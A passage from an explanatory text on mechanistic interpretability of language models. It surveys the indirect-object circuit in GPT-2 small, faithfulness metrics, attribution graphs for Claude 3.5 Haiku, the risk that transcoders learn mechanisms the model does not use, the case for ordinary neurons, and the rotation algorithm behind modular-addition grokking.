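An attention map of GPT-2 thus mostly shows its sink, and the rest needs checking by intervention. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for one task in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

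One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly this, in seven classes. ("S" stands for the subject, John.)

| Class of head | Acts at | Attends mainly to | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
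| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | that position, and the name, as things to avoid |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

The induction heads attend to "went", as the copying rule predicts, but the circuit uses their output to locate the first "John".

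### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Ordinary activation patching wasn't precise enough, because every later component reads the changed activation and the effect may travel by any route. They devised path patching to test one connection at a time. To test whether head $h$ matters to a receiver $R$:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John.
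2. Run it on the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats, and save the output of $h$.
3. Run the first sentence again, but let $R$ receive the saved output of $h$. Heads in between keep their original outputs.
4. Recompute everything after $R$ and see how far the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls.

Patching the paths from heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 to the logits greatly reduced the lead (the numbers give the layer and the head, counting from zero). These heads, called name movers, put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and applied the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 increased the lead instead. These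 negative name movers may hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong, but this is a guess.

Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then revealed four S-inhibition heads. With these heads patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads sent two signals, the name to avoid and the position to avoid, and the position signal had the larger effect.

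The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position in their output did at least 88% as much damage as altering it in the S-inhibition heads. Substituting a different repeated name at the same position did less than 8% as much. Wang and colleagues call the signal a pointer, because it gives the location of a piece of information without copying the information.

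### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A plausible explanation involving 26 heads could still be wrong or incomplete, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let $M$ be the whole model and $C$ the circuit. Let $F(C)$ be the average lead of the right name when only the heads in $C$ run normally and every other head's output is replaced by its average over sentences with three unrelated names.

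Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, $F(C)$, to be close to the full model's, $F(M)$. The circuit's lead was 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came closer, within 0.1 of the full model.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began to do the same job. They labelled eight of these heads backup name movers. A faithfulness test can miss such backups, because if a model has two parallel routes and either is enough, an explanation that includes only one can be perfectly faithful.

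Completeness is meant to catch this. For every set of heads $K$ in the circuit, removing $K$ should affect the circuit and the model equally, so that

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

stays small. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers built up $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, most of the original lead. The circuit therefore failed its hardest test. The sets that broke it mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

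Minimality requires every head to matter. For each head $v$, there should be some set $K$ of other heads such that removing $v$ along with $K$ gives a different result from removing $K$ alone. All the heads passed, but the bar was low, since some changed the lead by only about 1%.

The circuit also suggested a way to make GPT-2 choose the wrong name. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. When an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", came just before the clause in which John gives something away, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. With an extra mention of John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

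The explanation of the circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one MLP layer after the first did little harm, but removing all of those after the first destroyed the model's ability to pick the name, so the MLPs must do something necessary.

### Why backup heads appear

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads result from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of the network at random and so encourages redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation in language models trained without dropout, which counts against this guess.

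*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found compensation in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually partial and varied a lot from one token to the next. Possibly 30% of it comes from rescaling rather than from backup heads. Before the unembedding, a model rescales its final vector to a standard size. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what is left, including other components' contributions to the right token.

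Backup heads are hard to find because a perfectly dormant one looks the same as an irrelevant head while the main heads are working. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. On the sentences they used, removing the three name movers reduced a lead of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

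The method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But using it requires knowing which heads are the main ones, so someone must already have found part of the circuit.

### A score that depends on the ablation

The figure of 87% also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence,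 rather than an average, lowered the score, as did ablating at every token position.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the average leads gives 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt (75% and 200%) and then averaging gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. The circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual prompts. Scores varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably where the full model's lead was close to zero.

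Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task, which seems right. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next, so the test covers only the choice between names. Replacing the output with zeros removes that shared information too, so the circuit would also have to include whatever makes the model produce a name. A faithfulness score doesn't mean much unless we know which of these tasks the researchers were testing.

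### Why a head attends where it does

Path patching identified the heads that influence the name movers' queries. It did not show which part of their output makes "Mary" a better match than "John". Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, try to answer this with a method called ACC++. (Anthropic's QK attributions address a similar question using features.) ACC++ begins with the QK circuit, $\Omega = W_Q^{\top}W_K$. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting up a matrix, writes $\Omega$ as a sum of paired directions, $u_k$ for the query side and $v_k$ for the key side, each with a strength $\sigma_k$. The vector $x_i$ at the attending position is a sum of the outputs $o_m$ of earlier components. Leaving out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the attention score is then

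$$s_{ij}=x_i^{\top}\Omega\,x_j=\sum_m\sum_k (o_m\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

Each pair of a component $m$ and a direction $k$ is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then removes them in order, starting with the largest, until the weight drops below a threshold. The removed signals are the ones that caused the head to attend to that position. ACC++ uses the weight after the softmax because a signal that raises every position's score equally doesn't change that weight. It repeats the process for the attended position, then moves to the earlier heads that produced the signals, and so on back through the model.

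The method needs only one ordinary run of the model and no altered sentences, so it can produce a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the name task had 85 nodes and 154 connections on average, compared with 205 nodes and 639 connections for the method's predecessor.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits for prompts built from 15 sentence templates, each with the names in two orders. The answer is the first name in "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" and the second in "John and Mary … John gave a drink to". They then grouped the circuits by the number of signals shared between them. GPT-2's circuits fell into two clean clusters, one for each order. Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, had more clusters, which followed the wording of the templates.

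Head 9.9, the name mover, appears in both of GPT-2's clusters but receives very different signals in each. For "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers automatically labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes the same signal at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match. This can't work when the answer is the first name, and the signals in that case seem to be more general cues about parallel structure. This fits Miller and colleagues' finding that the original circuit was consistently more faithful when the answer was the second name. A single circuit averaged over both orders probably mixes two mechanisms.

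This is good evidence that the route to the answer varies with the prompt, although the two routes share many components and signals. The multilingual model mGPT shows the same mix of differences and shared parts. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with the Spanish and Portuguese circuits overlapping most.

The descriptions of the signals are less reliable. A language model wrote each one after reading passages that strongly activated the signal, and a language model then judged whether the description fitted those passages better than random ones. Descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Passing means only that the description did better than chance. Another limitation is that ACC++ can find that an MLP layer sent a signal, but not what caused the layer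 to send it.

### When the tokens have no names

Much of the circuit doesn't depend on the tokens being names, or even words. The duplicate-token heads also attended strongly to the earlier copy of a token in random sequences. In the sentence about Mary and John, they pass on roughly the information that the token at position 10 also occurred at position 4. A researcher could look for the same relation among amino acids or chess moves and test it by path patching.

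The relation alone would not reveal what the model uses it for. Wang and colleagues could interpret the pointer because they knew that the repeated name is the giver and that people rarely give drinks to themselves. Someone who knew only the positions could establish that the model avoids position 4, but would need to know the subject matter to explain why.

Sinks are also harder to recognise when the tokens are unfamiliar. A line break is obviously uninformative, but it may be much harder to tell that an image patch is. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites studies that found sinks on uninformative patches in models that handle images and text, and a recent argument that sinks store information about the whole input. The line-break test still works in these cases. If a token keeps its share of the attention after a researcher replaces its content, it probably attracts attention because of its position.

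A signal can also be causal without a description that passes the test. More than a third of the signals in GPT-2 small had no such description, but ACC++ had selected each one by its effect on where a head attends.

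## Tracing a whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

ACC++ explains where heads attend, but its traces stop at the MLP layers. A method from Anthropic traces computation through the MLP layers but takes the attention patterns as given. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to draw an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the features that contributed to one output on one prompt and how they affected each other. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

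### A stand-in for the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features, but it doesn't describe how a layer computed one feature from another. To capture that computation, researchers train a transcoder, which predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers. The transcoder replaces the layer's nonlinear step, so researchers can calculate the effect of one feature on the next directly from the weights.

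Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to the output of their own MLP layer and of every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat y^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell}=\text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

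JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training minimizes the sum of the squared difference between $\hat y^{\ell}$ and the real MLP output and a penalty for active features.

Writing to many layers keeps the graphs short, because models often amplify the same feature layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer.

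The copy is far from perfect. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy. A smaller research model with 18 layers did better, with an error of 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the research model with all its MLP layers replaced, its top token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (They had left out the easy prompts, where the original gave the right token a probability above 80%.)

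### Building the graph

A replacement that matches the original model's output half the time cannot be used to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. They run the original model once, record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to rescale vectors before each layer, and hold both fixed in the replacement. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder missed. Because these corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output, the match is not evidence for the explanation.

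With those parts frozen, the input to each feature $t$ is a plain sum over earlier features $s$:

$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads. Token embeddings and error terms also contribute to the input to $t$, and each contribution is one arrow in the graph. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and weight 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and weight 0.4, and an error term adds −0.2. The total is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. If the threshold is 1, the "say Austin" feature switches on with activation 3, two thirds of which comes from the "Texas" feature.

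Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each arrow and rescale so that the arrows into each node add up to one. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

If Dallas supplies 0.6 of the input to Texas, and Texas supplies 0.5 of the input to "say Austin", that path contributes 0.3. A direct arrow of 0.1 from Dallas to "say Austin" would raise Dallas's total to 0.4. The researchers keep the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so a person then labels the features and groups those that play the same role in this prompt.

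All this describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original. The researchers multiply the activations of a group of features by a number such as −2 and measure the effect on other groups and on the output. Because the experiment also freezes the attention patterns, a direct arrow from A to B will almost always pass this test. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, it is more informative to test whether inhibiting A also weakens C and changes the output.

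Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the original and replacement models in the same way. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The changes became much less similar over more layers, so the graphs are more reliable about nearby steps than about long chains.

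### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" with 98% probability. It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state as Texas. The text doesn't show which happens, because the word "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In Lindsey and colleagues' graph, features for Dallas, and to a lesser extent features for "state", activate a group of features about Texas. Separately, features for "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. Together, the two groups raise the logit of "Austin", partly through a group of "say Austin" features. A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to "say Austin", which looks like a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

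Lindsey and colleagues then multiplied the activations of one group at a time by −2. When they inhibited the Dallas group, the Texas and "say Austin" features fell to zero, and the top answers became the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the top answer was "Texas". Inhibiting the Texas group reduced "Austin" to 6%, and no other answer rose above 11%. Inhibiting the "state" group had little effect, leaving "Austin" at 91%.

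The best evidence came from replacing the middle step. The researchers ran a similar prompt about Oakland and found its California features. They went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places:

| Features switched on | City in the source prompt | Strength | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
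| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The prompt mentioned Dallas every time. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not explain why Haiku produced "Constantinople", so the model almost certainly has a step that takes in a place and helps to produce its capital.

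It's less clear how much of the normal computation runs through the features in the graph. The last three replacements needed four times the strength of the first two, perhaps because places that aren't US states fit this circuit less well. More generally, Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative values, or well above their usual level, before the output changed much. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism.

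Lindsey and colleagues used the same method to study how Haiku writes rhymes. Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the line ended with "habit" 95% of the time. They also tried to force the ending "green" by intervening at different tokens, which worked only at the line break. They found planned words of this kind in about half of the poems they examined.

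Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples from their successes. The graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successes covered a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, they could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also leave out inactive features, which matters when the explanation is that something failed to activate. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made up an answer, a researcher needs to know why those features were off.

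### Why the heads attended there

Freezing the attention patterns hides some computations completely. One prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" lead straight to that output. The graph doesn't show why any head attended to "Sally", although finding that token is the main function of an induction head. In this respect, the new method did worse than the one Elhage and colleagues used on two-layer models in 2021.

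Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap with what they call QK attributions. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. Say the attending position $i$ has features $f_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the attended position $j$ has features $g_n$ with activations $b_n$. Apart from scaling, the attention score is then

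$$s_{ij}=\sum_m\sum_n a_m b_n\,\big(f_m^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}W_K\,g_n\big)+\text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one from each position. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs made the head attend there.

A researcher also needs to know which attention heads carried each arrow in the graph. This is very hard to compute with transcoders, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues therefore put a sparse autoencoder at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer, but they lost the exact sums that transcoders had provided for the MLP layers.

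In the Aunt Sally example, an early group of heads connects first names to titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". At the position of "Sally", these heads add the information that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", later heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Preventing these later heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" stopped the copying, and the model predicted generic names for aunts instead. The textbook induction head matches identical tokens, but Haiku's heads also match by category, which may be part of the fuzzier behaviour that Scherlis's idealised heads did not capture.

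Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the queries of these heads flipped the answer to "No". The same heads seem to help check whether a stated sum is correct. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear sign of this.

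Kamath and colleagues explain the attention score before the softmax, not the final attention weight. A head may attend to one position because the others had low scores, and researchers still have to check for that by hand. Error terms also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, heads attended to the correct option because of "correct answer" features on "1945", but error terms hid much of how those features became active.

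### Where the names come in

The training, the arrows and the pruning involve no English. The words come from labels, which a person or a language model writes after looking at passages that activate a feature and the tokens it promotes. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones.

The group labels are often loose. One feature in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas. A feature in the "say Austin" group activates on landmarks in central Texas, but it was put there because it promotes "Austin". In a graph about Michael Jordan, one of the grouped features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.

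Addition is one of the few areas where the researchers could check a feature's label completely, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From text examples alone, they had thought one feature meant that the answer ends in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The arrows in and out of the feature are the same under either label, so the graph could have been causally right even with the wrong label. Researchers can't test every possible input for refusals or diagnoses, where wrong labels are presumably more common and harder to notice.

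An attribution graph can be wrong in two separate ways. It may get the causes wrong, because the replacement model reaches the output by a route that the original doesn't take, or it may mislabel the features even if the causes are right. Interventions on the original model mainly test the causes, since switching on the California features would have produced "Sacramento" whatever they were called.

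Researchers can test a feature's name by using it to predict when the feature will be active on new text. Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on features that seemed to mean "say 'during'". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve, so each feature evidently stood for something narrower. Grouping such features by hand gives a tidier graph, but the group is partly the researcher's own construction.

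### Right outputs by the wrong route

A wrong name makes a researcher's account somewhat less accurate, but an error about causes could make the whole graph misleading. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a small example in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original layer doesn't use. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using $|x|=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns this method. Olah then repeated one list, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder added a feature that detects $p$ and outputs all of it at once, although the original layer processes $p$ like any other list.

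The penalty on active features causes this, because handling $p$ properly takes three active features and memorising it takes one. Both methods give the right output on $p$, so comparing outputs there wouldn't reveal the difference, but changing the input slightly does. Suppose the memorising feature outputs $p\cdot\text{ReLU}(p\cdot x-2)$. On $p$ this gives 1 in each of the first three places. If the first number drops to 0.9, the correct output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), as if the three numbers depended on one another.

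Olah also suggests a remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This removed the memorising feature in the toy example, though Olah calls the results very preliminary. Olah also notes that an ordinary transcoder can depart only so far from the model's own computation, because it must reproduce the model's state after every layer.

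Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the model's own computation, because an early feature can supply the output of a much later layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post from February 2026, gives an example using a two-layer network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer works out the XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with eight features in the first layer and none active in the second, replacing the two-step calculation with a lookup table. An ordinary transcoder on each layer kept the two steps.

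The post again traces the problem to the training penalty. Part of the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all of a feature's output vectors. A feature that writes to four layers with strength 1 has a length of $\sqrt4=2$, while four separate features that each write to one layer with strength 1 have a total length of 4. Training therefore favours early features that write to many layers, even if they skip a real step.

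Real models show signs of this. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, recites the MIT software licence. Where the next word is "sell", ordinary transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting these features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer transcoder had no such features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation.

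The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, so the ordinary transcoders might be the ones showing structure that isn't there. In the comments, a reader objected that the licence case might come from a single missing feature. The reply was that the penalty encourages such omissions. The post's preferred fix is to penalise each layer's output vectors separately, but another reader who had tried something similar on a Qwen model saw little change in how the features were spread over the layers.

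In the Dallas example, this objection casts more doubt on the direct arrow from Dallas to "say Austin" than on the Texas step. The bias removes intermediate steps, so it is a poor explanation for why a Texas step appeared, and the replacement experiments support that step independently. A cross-layer transcoder could create the direct arrow by skipping a step, and none of the replacements tested that arrow.

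### The case for ordinary neurons

If transcoders can mislead, one option is to go back to the model's own neurons. Researchers had largely given up on these because many seemed to have several unrelated meanings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers. They measured the MLP layer's output after it returns to the residual stream, where single coordinates need not mean anything, instead of the neurons one step earlier. On a subject-verb agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which matched sparse autoencoder features.

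Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in a Llama model. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. This makes it less likely that the Texas step is a by-product of transcoders, although the evidence comes from a different model.

The interpretability company Goodfire has made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), which rejects the evidence that first led researchers to the idea of superposition. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In*, which reported that InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several dog neurons, but now considers this a misreading because nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car. Cammarata attributes the messy last layers of InceptionV1 to design flaws. After ordinary improvements to the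 design, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% are not yet understood, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata argues more generally that neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs mostly acquired them by association. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

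Goodfire followed this with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a newer Qwen model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, counting only damage that a simulation could repair.

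The main opposing evidence comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who tested neurons as an alternative to transcoders. Even after they set weak activations to zero, neurons did substantially worse than both kinds of transcoder on all their measures, including how well a language model could interpret them. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started also found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits the change since then to better tools and newer models. That is plausible, but the essay is a self-described working hypothesis with preliminary audits, and its percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single job. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons do have several meanings.

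These results conflict less than they appear to. Arora and colleagues measured how few neurons can reproduce a behaviour, and compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues mostly measured how easy the units are to interpret and how well they reproduce the model. A fair comparison of neurons and cross-layer transcoders would use the same model, labelling tools and interventions for both.

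One clear advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model, so they cannot replace its mechanism with an invented one, as a transcoder can. But the method Arora and colleagues use to trace neuron circuits also freezes the attention patterns, so it does not solve the Aunt Sally problem. Someone must still name the neurons, too, and "diy" would be too narrow a label for a neuron that also detects "do it yourself".

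## Arithmetic done with rotations

Ameisen and colleagues could test an addition feature on all 10,000 sums in its range. In a small enough network, researchers can go further and write down a formula for most of the calculation. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives such a formula for a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, the count returns to zero at a fixed number, as a clock starts again after 12, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12.

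The transformer takes three tokens as input (a, b and an equals sign) and outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

### Adding angles

The trained network represents a number as a point on a circle. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, let $w=2\pi k/113$. The embedding turns $a$ into $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point at angle $wa$. Adding $b$ then means rotating by a further angle $wb$, and a full turn brings the count back to zero. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points according to the usual trigonometric identities:

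$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b))=\sin(wa)\cos(wb)+\cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The output matrices then give each candidate answer $c$ the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))=\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc)+\sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This last step is only a weighted sum, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed numbers for each $c$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

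For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2. With $k=1$, each number is 360/7 = 51.4 degrees further round the circle than the one before, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their coordinates are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 for the cosine of the sum and 0.97 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 2, at 102.9 degrees. The first row below gives the scores for this frequency, and the next two repeat the sum with other frequencies.

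| Frequency | c = 2 | c = 1 or 3 | c = 0 or 4 | c = 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Total | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers get 0.62. Different wrong answers score highest at each frequency, but only the correct answer, 2, scores 1 at all of them, so adding the scores widens the gap between 2 and the rest.

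This matters much more with 113 numbers. On any single circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores about 2.6.

### Evidence from formulas and ablations

The first clue was periodic structure. The embedding matrix had large components at only six of the 56 distinct frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of those. Attention weights and neuron activations also rose and fell regularly as the inputs changed. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

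Regular patterns could still be a side effect, so Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the network with the formulas describing them. Substituting the formulas for those 433 neurons raised the loss by only 3%. Replacing the logits with a weighted sum of the five cosines of $w(a+b-c)$ lowered the test loss from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the parts that the formula leaves out were apparently noise.

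Ablation also supported this. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing ten directions from the neuron activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

### Progress before accuracy

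The network showed grokking, which means it learned to handle new examples long after it had fitted its training examples. It soon got all the training pairs right but most others wrong. Its accuracy on unseen pairs shot up to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

Knowing the algorithm let Nanda and colleagues look for progress before the jump. They defined two measures:

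- Restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the logits. It falls as the rotation method starts to work.
- Excluded loss removes those five frequencies and tests the network on its training pairs. It rises as the network comes to rely on rotation for sums that it had memorised.

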